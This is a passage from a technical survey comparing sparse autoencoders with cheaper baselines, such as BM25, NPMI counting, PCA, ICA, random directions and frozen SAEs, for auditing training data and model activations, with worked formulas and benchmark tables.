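For GSM8K, a language model would describe the reasoning in each solution and ignore the problem's subject. An ordinary embedding model would turn the descriptions into vectors, and k-means would sort them into three clusters. The naming, the accuracy test and the z-scores would stay the same. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for extracting the facet with Claude 3 Haiku. At that rate, extracting a facet from 1,000 solutions would cost less than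 50 cents.

If this baseline produced style clusters with an accuracy of at least 0.68 and z-scores near zero, the GSM8K result would no longer be a reason to prefer an SAE. The baseline might also fail, because descriptions of reasoning could easily mention hours or prices, and the clusters would then reflect subject matter again. The SAE's filter would then have done something that asking a language model directly could not. If the two methods found different but equally accurate styles, that would be a reason to use both.

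The two methods would differ in cost even if they were equally accurate. The SAE method can reuse its embeddings, as in model diffing, so each new axis needs only a new filter. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that extracting ten facets from 100,000 conversations would cost about $450. This favours the SAE method for an analyst who wants to try many axes on a large collection. For a single axis, which method is cheaper depends on the price of running the reader model.

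## Searching training data by keyword, co-occurrence and embedding

Clustering groups whole documents, so it can easily miss a pattern that affects only a few documents, or only the last sentence of each. Such patterns matter because a model trained on the data can learn them. People used search engines and word counts to look for them long before SAEs existed, and both methods still take little enough compute to try first.

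### Search needs a query, counting does not

A keyword search returns every text that contains a given word or phrase. BM25, a standard ranking formula, also puts the results in order. For each query word t, a text d receives

score(t, d) = idf(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

and the text's total is the sum over all query words. Here f is how often the word occurs in the text, L is the text's length divided by the average length, and idf(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constant b sets how much long texts lose, and k limits the benefit of repetition. With k = 1.5 and a text of average length, a word that occurs ten times scores only 2.2 times as much as a word that occurs once.

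BM25 matches words, so a search for "apology" misses "I'm so sorry". Embedding search compares the dense embedding of the query with that of each text. It can find "I'm so sorry", but it may rank an essay about how to apologise higher, because the essay's subject is closer to the query. Query expansion helps with both problems by using a language model to write phrases that might occur in the texts the user wants, then searching with those phrases.

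All these methods start from a query, so the user has already specified the pattern. They are good for checking a suspicion, and the results may contain a surprise, but the search itself doesn't support a discovery claim. Counting n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) doesn't require a query. For example, a program can count every five-word sequence in a dataset and list those that are much more common after one kind of prompt than after others. Nobody picks the phrase beforehand, so this is unsupervised discovery in the same sense as ranking an SAE's latents. The disadvantage is that the list is long and mostly boilerplate.

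### Counting pairs

A program can also count which features occur together in the same text. The usual measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts with features i and j, and p(i,j) is the share with both, then

NPMI = ln[p(i,j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −ln p(i,j)

The NPMI is 1 if the features always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 20 are in Croatian, 30 are full of emojis, and 10 are both. If the features were independent, we would expect 0.6 texts with both. The NPMI is ln(0.01 / 0.0006) / −ln 0.01 = 2.81 / 4.61, or about 0.61.

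NPMI is unreliable for rare features, since two words that each occur only once, in the same text, have the maximum NPMI of 1. This matters for SAEs because 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs. If every latent were active in two random texts out of 1,000, about 3,800 pairs would be active in the same two texts by chance. With three texts each, about 11 pairs would match.

Jiang and colleagues used NPMI to search for unexpected links between latents. Many pairs with a high NPMI are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so they kept only pairs whose labels have dissimilar dense embeddings. They also removed latents with purely grammatical labels and, on real data, pairs that fire on the same or neighbouring tokens, because such pairs are often one concept under two labels. A person then has to read the texts in which the remaining pairs occur together.

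### Planted links and real ones

To test the SAE method, Jiang and colleagues added ten generated texts to 990 texts from the Pile. The planted correlations were Croatian with emojis, the rules of baseball with slang, and economics with both an academic tone and conservative opinions. The SAE method recovered them. The baseline was a language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations. Over ten runs, each with the texts in a different order, it found the planted correlations in some runs and missed them in others, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness.

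In a larger version with 10,000 texts, the language model read ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each link, for each share of planted texts.

| Planted link | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative opinions | 1 | 3 | 6 |

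A user who pooled the ten lists would therefore have had all four links at 0.5%, among up to 100 proposals. At 0.2%, each batch held only about two planted texts, while the SAE method could count all 20 at once. Counting words would have the same advantage over reading.

The two methods also had different numbers of guesses. The language model could list ten correlations per batch, while the SAE method returned every pair above its thresholds. A pair counted as relevant if its labels contained certain keywords, and "Russian" was an accepted keyword for the Croatian texts. The SAE method also works only if the SAE has suitable latents. An SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, recovered none of the links, probably because it often had no latent for the planted concept, such as Croatian or Slavic text.

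On real data, Jiang and colleagues searched 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile. A judge checked a sample of texts for both features of each proposed pair, which gave each pair a verified NPMI. The SAE's pairs generally had higher verified NPMIs than those from the language model or from a correlated topic model, which infers topics from words that occur together and allows topics to be correlated. Random pairs of latents mostly scored low, so choosing pairs by NPMI helped.

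The comparison still favours the SAE method, which had already discarded every pair with an NPMI below 0.6, while the language model's proposals went to the judge unfiltered. One of those proposals linked criticism of "fake news" to Russian interference in elections and had a verified NPMI of 0. A user with the judge's verdicts would drop it. The comparison also didn't include direct counts of word pairs. The topic model was a weak substitute for them, because it had only 100 topics and treated each text's top five as present.

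A high NPMI doesn't make a link interesting. One of the language model's highest-scoring proposals for the Pile, at 0.94, was that medical studies use medical terminology. The two highlighted SAE links for the Pile were between software and question-and-answer formats, and between biographies and lists of categories. These reflect two of the Pile's main sources, StackExchange and Wikipedia. Jiang and colleagues say that the language model found nothing similar, but its list includes links between programming and question-and-answer formats (0.84), and between places and category metadata. The SAE did better on the comments, where it linked offensive language to race, gender and religion.

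### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 training examples from Tulu 3 for pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the response, that occurred together. Tulu 3 is a chat model that the research institute Ai2 made from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its training data. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompt co-occurred with latents for hope in the response. When the researchers read the examples, they found mathematics problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

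To test whether the model had learned the habit, they derived five possible triggers from the data and wrote new prompts that varied them. As they had predicted from the dataset search, Tulu 3 used the phrase, most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It even did so on some coding problems, while Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never did.

Jiang and colleagues note that the phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training answers, and *Tulu 3* (2024) prints an evaluation prompt that requires the same closing words. It is unclear whether the developers wanted Tulu 3 to learn to use the phrase. Anyone who had read the instruction could have guessed that the phrase would be common in the data, but not which prompts would trigger it.

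In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the same habit without an SAE. They found the link in more than 100,000 training examples, and when a prompt contained "1." and "2.", the answer included the phrase 93% of the time. They also trained models on versions of the data, and a model that never saw the phrase in this training never used it, so the habit must come from these examples and not from Llama's earlier training. But they started from the model's answers and cite the earlier paper, so they did not discover the pattern independently.

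We can estimate from their numbers whether plain counting would have found the five-word phrase. The full dataset has about 940,000 examples, so the phrase appears in more than 10% of the answers, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain it over 1,000 times. If it hardly ever occurred after other prompts, its NPMI with numbered prompts would be about 0.97. A program that counted every five-word sequence in the answers and compared the counts for prompts with and without numbered parts would almost certainly have ranked the phrase near the top.

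Someone reading the phrase counts would still have had to notice it among phrases such as the standard openings of coding answers. The SAE method also depended on a reader, because a link between lists and hope is hard to interpret until someone reads the examples. Neither paper reports the phrase count as a control, although it would take a few minutes on an ordinary computer. Nobody ran the short-phrase control for HypotheSAEs either.

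The language-model baseline failed here, but not because the phrase was rare. It processed the examples in batches of 1,000, each of which probably contained about 100 copies of the phrase. Its 100 proposals included links between translation requests and translations, and between mathematical word problems and step-by-step solutions. These correctly describe what the dataset is for. Prompting the model to look for odd or unnecessary phrases might have worked better.

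### Finding texts with a given property

Once a pattern has a name, an auditor may want more examples of it. Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark for this search from six datasets of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 queries per dataset. Each query describes a property, such as a model admitting it lacks information, and a language model judged which texts have that property.

The SAE method finds latents whose labels resemble the query, has a language model sort them by relevance, and scores each text by a weighted sum of the latents' activations. The baselines were BM25 with query expansion and several dense embeddings with and without query expansion. The strongest baseline was OpenAI's embedding model with query expansion, which merged the rankings for 18 generated phrases.

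The score is mean average precision, which is the average precision of each query, averaged over all queries. To compute a query's average precision, one takes, for each relevant text in the ranking, the share of texts up to and including it that are relevant, and then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant texts, ranked first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

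| Dataset | OpenAI embedding with expansion | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE was clearly better than the embedding on three datasets, about equal on two and worse on one. Merging their rankings gave the best result on every dataset except the reasoning traces. On average across the six, the SAE scored 0.02 higher than the embedding, and the combination scored 0.05 higher than the SAE, which is a good reason to use both. The experiment merged only this pair, so it doesn't show how much merging BM25 with an embedding would help. However, Jiang and colleagues also found that the SAE's ranking of the relevant texts differed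 more from the other methods' rankings than those differed from one another.

The SAE improved most on searches for properties that are present in a text but not mentioned in it. When the query was for answers stuck in a loop, the plain OpenAI embedding returned a text about corrupted memory, whereas the SAE returned a French answer that kept repeating "de la peur et". Average precision on this query rose from 0.13 with the expanded embedding to 0.53 with the SAE. It rose from 0.24 to 0.81 for prompts that mix languages, and from 0.07 to 0.48 for prompts with emojis. A short script could detect emojis almost perfectly, and repeated phrases and language switches are not much harder to detect. The SAE did far worse on requests for fiction (0.11 against 0.72) and for jokes (0.44 against 0.86).

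The differences also shrink when a language model reranks the top 50 results. After reranking, the SAE method had a higher share of relevant texts in the top ten on three datasets, and the embedding method did on the other three. An auditor who reads only the top ten would have little reason to prefer either method.

### What training data can tell an auditor

Keyword search works well when a distinctive name triggers the behaviour. Murray and colleagues noticed that Tulu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. They searched the training data for "iPhone 13" and found several refusals to give technical details of the phone.

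A style is harder to search for. Tulu 3 sometimes responds to formal, elaborate prompts with code that nobody requested. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of these cases come from a single coding dataset, but an auditor would first have to think of "elucidate". Counting every word by source dataset would avoid the guess, at the price of another long list. Murray and colleagues instead built a tool called TURF, which works backwards from a strange answer:

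1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each training response.
2. k-means sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters.
3. A language model picks out what is wrong with the strange answer, and embedding search finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions.
4. The tool counts which prompt clusters occur most often in those examples, and reports the one that also fits the strange prompt.

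For the unrequested code, formal vocabulary came up 831 times in the 1,000 matches. Murray and colleagues found that embeddings of whole prompts mixed meaning with form, and that embeddings of short descriptions worked much better. This is some evidence in favour of the facet baseline that the clustering experiments did not include.

Even a perfect search shows only what the training data contains, and a model may learn something else from it. About 250 of Tulu 3's training examples correctly reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. An auditor who searched the data for errors would find nothing wrong with those examples. The model makes this mistake because the data contained too few true claims in the same form. Murray and colleagues confirmed this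 by adding some and retraining the model, which then rejected fewer true claims.

How often a pattern appears in the training data also doesn't reliably predict its effect on the model. Only 220 of Tulu 3's training examples are about who made it, yet it sometimes generates claims that Ai2 also made other companies' models. Later training stages strengthened some learned behaviors and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which.

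Most auditors of commercial models can't search the training data. Murray and colleagues found similar failures in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models by varying prompts automatically, but they traced causes only in Tulu 3, whose data is public. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, labeled 5 + 8 = 13 incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They mapped out which sums it rejects, but without the training data, an auditor can only guess which examples caused the errors. Auditors can still study the model's answers and, if they have access to its weights, its activations.

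## Random directions, PCA, ICA and single neurons

An auditor who can read a model's activations needs a list of directions to examine. Training an SAE produces one, but four other methods take much less compute: drawing random directions, taking principal components, taking independent components, and reading single neurons. Each can serve as a control for an SAE.

### What each method looks for

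Random directions and single neurons are both chosen without optimisation. A random direction is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, scaled to length 1. Single neurons are the coordinates of the activation vector, so they need no calculation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Peng and colleagues note that PCA minimises the reconstruction error of an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear. An SAE therefore differs from PCA in its nonlinear encoder and its sparsity constraint.

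Independent component analysis (ICA) subtracts the average activation and rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, a step called whitening. It then rotates the axes until the values along each one are as far from a normal distribution as possible. The idea is that a direction mixing many unrelated concepts has roughly bell-shaped values, whereas a direction for one rare concept is near zero on most tokens and large on a few. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, measure this with excess kurtosis. For the values z along a direction, with average m, it is

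κ = average of (z − m)⁴ / (average of (z − m)²)² − 3

which is 0 for a normal distribution and high for rare, large values.

The methods also differ in how many directions they can return. The benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates.

| Method | What it optimises | Directions for one layer of Gemma 2 2B |
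|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Nothing | No limit |
| Single neurons | Nothing | 2,304 |
| PCA | Variance | At most 2,304 |
| Standard ICA | Distance from a normal distribution | At most 2,304 |
| SAE | Reconstruction from few active latents | About 16,000 to 1 million |

Each PCA or ICA component has a positive and a negative side, which can respond to different things. Treating the sides as separate features doubles the maximum number of features to 4,608.

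### Two features 60 degrees apart

A small example shows why these methods can disagree. Suppose a model has two features, represented by directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. Every activation is either f₁ or f₂, each half the time. The uncentred second-moment matrix, which PCA uses if it doesn't subtract the average first, is

M = ½ f₁f₁ᵀ + ½ f₂f₂ᵀ

With f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.5, 0.87), its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25. The leading eigenvector lies halfway between the two features and has a cosine of 0.87 with each. The other eigenvector points along f₁ − f₂, so PCA returns neither feature. PCA usually subtracts the average first, which leaves only the f₁ − f₂ direction. This direction separates the two features perfectly, but a person labelling it would see two unrelated kinds of text at its two ends.

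An SAE's sparsity penalty favors the true features. With f₁ and f₂ as its latents, the SAE can reconstruct each activation from one latent with a value of 1. Reconstructing f₁ from the two eigenvectors takes values of 0.87 and 0.5, which add up to 1.37, so the penalty is larger.

ICA also fails here, because it assumes features occur independently, and in this example one is present exactly when the other is absent. Now suppose each feature is active on 10% of tokens, independently of the other. PCA still returns the direction between them, but ICA recovers both features, because whitening puts them at right angles, and the excess kurtosis is then 5.1 along each feature and 2.6 halfway between them.

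ICA can recover features if they are independent, at most one of them is normally distributed, and there are no more features than coordinates. Features of real text are often not independent, since a passage in French is seldom also in German. There are probably also more features than coordinates, if models really do represent more concepts than they have neurons. With a third feature in the same plane, ICA and PCA could still return at most two directions, while an SAE could have a latent for each feature.

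### The comparison of 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared an SAE with all four alternatives on small Pythia models. They scored 150 directions from each method. GPT-4 labelled each direction from five text fragments that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict activations on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. Each direction's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

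The SAE's latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. In layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. ICA was the best of the alternatives. The coordinates of the residual stream, the activation vector that passes from layer to layer, were no more interpretable than random directions.

Cunningham and colleagues checked other explanations for the SAE's lead. SAEs with fewer latents than the activation vector has coordinates were about as interpretable as larger ones, so the lead didn't depend on having more directions. When they used only random fragments, all scores fell, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. All methods used the same labelling model, and PCA had as much data as the SAE. ICA had less, about 4 million activations from the residual stream, because it was slow to converge.

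The researchers also compared the SAE with PCA on a known task. A model is given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". They replaced parts of its activations with those from a sentence about Vanessa, one direction at a time, until its predictions resembled those for the other sentence. The SAE needed fewer and smaller replacements than PCA. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not do as well as the SAE, which suggests that sparsity mattered. This is good evidence that SAE directions suit that task, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

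### A stronger version of ICA

Liu and Han argue that earlier work underestimated ICA because the standard software often fails on language-model activations. With a million activations per layer, the software converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. They scaled every activation to the same length and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged, which raised the number to 10. The 2023 baseline used a standard implementation, so it may have understated what ICA can do.

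They then repeated part of *SAEBench* on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In one test, a classifier had to recognise a known concept, such as a news topic, from only a few features. ICA did about as well as public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. In a second test, the researchers removed the features most closely tied to one class and measured whether this damaged the classifier for that class more than the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the researchers removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs caught up as that number grew. Liu and Han warn that the second test is sensitive to its settings.

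Experts also tried to label 150 randomly chosen ICA components. They labelled 127 with high confidence, and a second expert fully supported 121 of those labels after testing them on new prompts. For example, a component labelled "gaming language" responded strongly to a sentence about saving an ultimate attack for the enemy's advance, but hardly at all to a similar sentence about saving an announcement for the guests' arrival. Of the 143 components the experts sorted by type, 98 responded to single words, short phrases or surface features such as capital letters. The audit sampled only ICA components, so it can't show whether SAE latents or random directions are harder to label.

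For each ICA component, Liu and Han also looked for the most similar SAE direction. In Gemma, the cosines in their sampled examples ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. The closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of this size would also have a cosine of about 0.09 with any given vector, so the SAE had missed some ICA components altogether. This doesn't show that all of those components are useful.

ICA exposed a wrong label on an SAE latent. The latent's public label was "positive affirmations and encouragement", but the latent was close to an ICA component that an expert had labelled "female-centered narrative". On test prompts, the latent's activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman's hobbies, 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 for one about a man who likes cars and football. This supports the expert's reading, but carefully checking the latent without ICA could have led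 to the same correction.

ICA also needs far less data than SAEs. Liu and Han fitted it to a million activations per layer, while each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. This difference matters most for a new model or for a layer that has no public SAE.

### Other tests with known concepts

*SAEBench* compares SAEs with PCA and two neuron baselines, which are MLP neurons (those inside a layer's feed-forward block) and coordinates of the residual stream. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, SAE latents had significantly higher automated interpretability scores than all three baselines. SAEs also did better when a classifier could use only a few features. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, classifiers limited to a few coordinates of the residual stream had an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. The SAEs' lead over PCA grew as the number of features rose from one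 to five.

In a causal test, however, SAE latents did no better than plain coordinates. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) looked for the features that carry a known variable in a task such as arithmetic or answering multiple-choice questions. It replaced the features' values with those from an altered question, for example one with its answers in a different order, and checked whether the model's output changed as expected. A supervised method, which learned its directions for the task, did best. An SAE latent can therefore be easier to label than a neuron but no better at isolating a variable the model uses.

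*AxBench* used 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. Its PCA row gives results for the first principal component of the activations on texts that contain the concept. A related method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), pairs activations at random, takes the difference within each pair and applies PCA to the differences. The table shows averages over two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

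| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE latent that supplied the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Compared with the SAE, PCA did worse on both tasks, and LAT did slightly better at detection but worse at steering. This is an odd test of unsupervised methods, because PCA received texts that a language model had written to contain the concept. Fitting PCA to all the texts made no significant difference. The table has no rows for random directions, ICA or single neurons.

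In the two SAE rows, using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE therefore usually had a good latent for the concept, but it was often not the one with the matching label. For PCA, *AxBench* used only the first component, and a later one might have detected the concept much better.

### Thresholds and the discovery papers

A comparison can also fail because of the rule for counting a feature as active. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most tokens, but a PCA or ICA component is almost never zero and is positive on perhaps half of them. If tokens were independent, such a component would have about a one-in-a-million chance of never being positive in a 20-token text. If any positive value counted as active, nearly every document would therefore contain the component, and ranking components by how many documents contain them would be uninformative.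 Under the same independence assumption, a threshold that only 0.1% of tokens pass would make the component active in about 26% of 300-token documents, so datasets could differ in how often they contain it.

Published comparisons differ in how they handle this. Cunningham and colleagues set negative values to zero for random directions and residual-stream coordinates. They also checked whether the SAE's thresholds explained its lead, and report that they did not. Liu and Han split each component into its positive and negative sides for the classifier tests. Karvonen and colleagues treated every PCA component as a latent, which left almost all of them active on every token. Their interpretability result may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to describe a feature that is always active.

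*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with two versions of PCA, both of which handle the first component separately. The fixed version always uses the next 64 components, while the selective version picks the 64 with the largest values for each token. On Gemma 2 2B, the fixed version left 52% of the variance unexplained, the selective version 43% and a standard SAE 21%. The SAE also reconstructed better on the other eight models. Selectivity explains some of the SAE's advantage in reconstruction, but most of it remains.

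None of these results shows which method would find more unknown patterns. Among the discovery papers, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026) comes closest, but it evaluates PCA and raw embedding coordinates only on label quality. In their main comparisons, Jiang et al. and Kempf et al. compare SAEs with language models rather than with other directions.

The search for Grok-4's habits would be a good place to test this. ICA on the same layer of Llama 3.3 70B could supply up to 16,384 one-sided features, compared with 61,521 labelled latents. An experimenter could set each feature's threshold so that it is active as often as a typical latent, and keep the labelling model, the number of hypotheses and the judge the same. Random directions with thresholds set the same way would show how much the labelling model can find without any learned features. A habit as common as offering further help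 might well appear in all three lists of hypotheses. The garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers would be a harder test.

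## Dictionaries and networks with random parts

Using random directions as a baseline discards everything an SAE has learned. Other null controls randomise one component and leave the rest of the method unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues freeze part of the SAE at random values and train the rest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights.

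Freezing part of the SAE shows which test scores depend on training that part, and randomising the network shows which depend on what it learned.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions f₁, f₂, … in a space of 100 dimensions and constructed each activation as

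x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and cᵢ is the feature's strength. On average, 20 features are present at once. In the simpler version, all features are equally common. In the more realistic, long-tailed version, the most common features are present in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million.

They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents of which about 20 are active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a batch of tokens instead of K for each token, and Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow latents in nested groups. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

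| SAE type | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The SAEs that failed to recover the features still reconstructed the activations fairly well. The usual measure is explained variance,

EV = 1 − average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

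where x̄ is the average activation. It was about 0.67 when the features were equally common and 0.71 in the long-tailed version. An SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong directions because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions are very crowded, and many different combinations add up to nearly the same vector.

In the long-tailed version, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so training rewards an SAE mainly for learning those. This matters for discovery because a pattern nobody has noticed is more likely to be rare.

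The exact percentages probably don't carry over to language models. The 20 active features share 100 dimensions, which is much more crowded than in the main experiment on a real model, where about 160 active latents share 2,304. The artificial features are also independent of one another, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other types. TopK's lead may be specific to artificial data, because on real activations its frozen versions came about as close to the trained SAE as those of other types did.

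### Three ways to freeze an SAE

For the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They compared each fully trained SAE with three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random direction, and training determines only when the latent is active.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and training sets only the latent's threshold and its direction.
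- With a partly frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder trains freely.

Besides reconstruction and automated interpretability, they ran two tests from *SAEBench*. In sparse probing, a classifier could use only the one or five latents that best separated the examples. In causal editing, they transferred selected latent values from one name to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

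The table gives averages over three training runs of the BatchTopK SAE.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Partly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

With JumpReLU, the frozen decoder explained 0.58 of the variance and the frozen encoder about 0.60, again compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE.

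No single control in the paper matches trained SAEs in both probing and causal editing. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 in probing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs, but only 0.55 in editing. The partly frozen decoder scores 0.73 in editing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs, but only 0.66 in probing. The paper's headline claim that the controls match trained SAEs uses the frozen decoder's probing score and the partly frozen decoder's editing score.

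The paper's own significance tests also count against the claim that the controls "match" the trained SAE. Two types of SAE, three layers (two in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B) and five versions of the controls give 30 comparisons. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30, at probing with one latent in 21 and at causal editing in 20. In the remaining comparisons, three training runs per version are too few to show that the scores are equal.

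The editing scores look closer than they are because an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5. It would never make the intended change, but it would preserve everything else. On layer 12, the frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is about a quarter of the trained SAE's, and the frozen encoder's is nearly two thirds. On layer 19 and in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.49. The scores on those two layers are therefore nearly tied because hardly any SAE could pass the test.

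The frozen decoder is also only partly random. In the version shown above, the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions reflected how the activations vary. When they drew directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

### Readable latents and the encoder

Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random latents per SAE for interpretability. GPT-4o-mini labelled each latent from up to 15 texts, then sorted 100 other texts by whether they activated the latent, as half of them did. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the SAE with a partly frozen decoder.

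This near-tie is less surprising given how latents are labelled. A latent's label comes from the texts that activate it, and the encoder determines which texts those are. With a frozen or partly frozen decoder, the encoder is fully trained, so the interpretability score tests a learned part of the SAE. Only the frozen encoder randomises what a latent responds to. In that variant, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, though that is still surprisingly high for random weights. The best latents from the frozen encoder and the partly frozen decoder included ones for measurements, future events and deadlines, and words of kindness.

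Dataset diffing with an SAE counts active latents, which requires only the encoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant of the three controls for this method.

Some of the interpretability score may come from sparsity alone. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied a similar test to the neurons of small language models. Neurons scored 0.87 in a network that allows only a few of them to be active at a time, 0.67 in an ordinary network of the same width, and 0.61 in an ordinary network that predicted text as well as the sparse one. These networks were all trained, so the sparsity limit may have made the neurons clearer rather than just raising their scores. But a random control that is active on most tokens would be at a disadvantage, like the PCA components in *SAEBench*. The frozen SAEs avoid this problem because they have the same number of active latents as the trained SAE.

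### What a cosine of 0.8 allows

The partly frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE, but a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. Let r be a latent's random starting direction, with length 1. At the limit of the constraint, the latent's direction is

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, training can choose 36% of the squared length, which amounts to turning the latent by 37 degrees. The closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given feature in this space. If that latent turns 37 degrees towards the feature, the cosine rises to about 0.67.

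Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and infer that the latents can't align with true features. They are right about exact alignment, but a latent may still represent a feature usefully at a cosine of 0.67, which is below the threshold they used on the artificial features.

They also tried stricter limits on the decoder. The table combines those results with the fully frozen decoder from the same uniform random start.

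| Lowest allowed cosine with the random start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Among the three partly frozen versions, probing and editing scores change little as the limit tightens. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests are insensitive to what the SAE has learned. For causal editing, the first row suggests instead that a small learned component accounts for much of the improvement from training. Allowing training to change just 10% of the squared length closes about three quarters of the editing gap between the fully frozen and the trained SAE, and about 60% of the reconstruction gap. Probing scores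 show no such jump, so the paper's criticism is stronger for probing.

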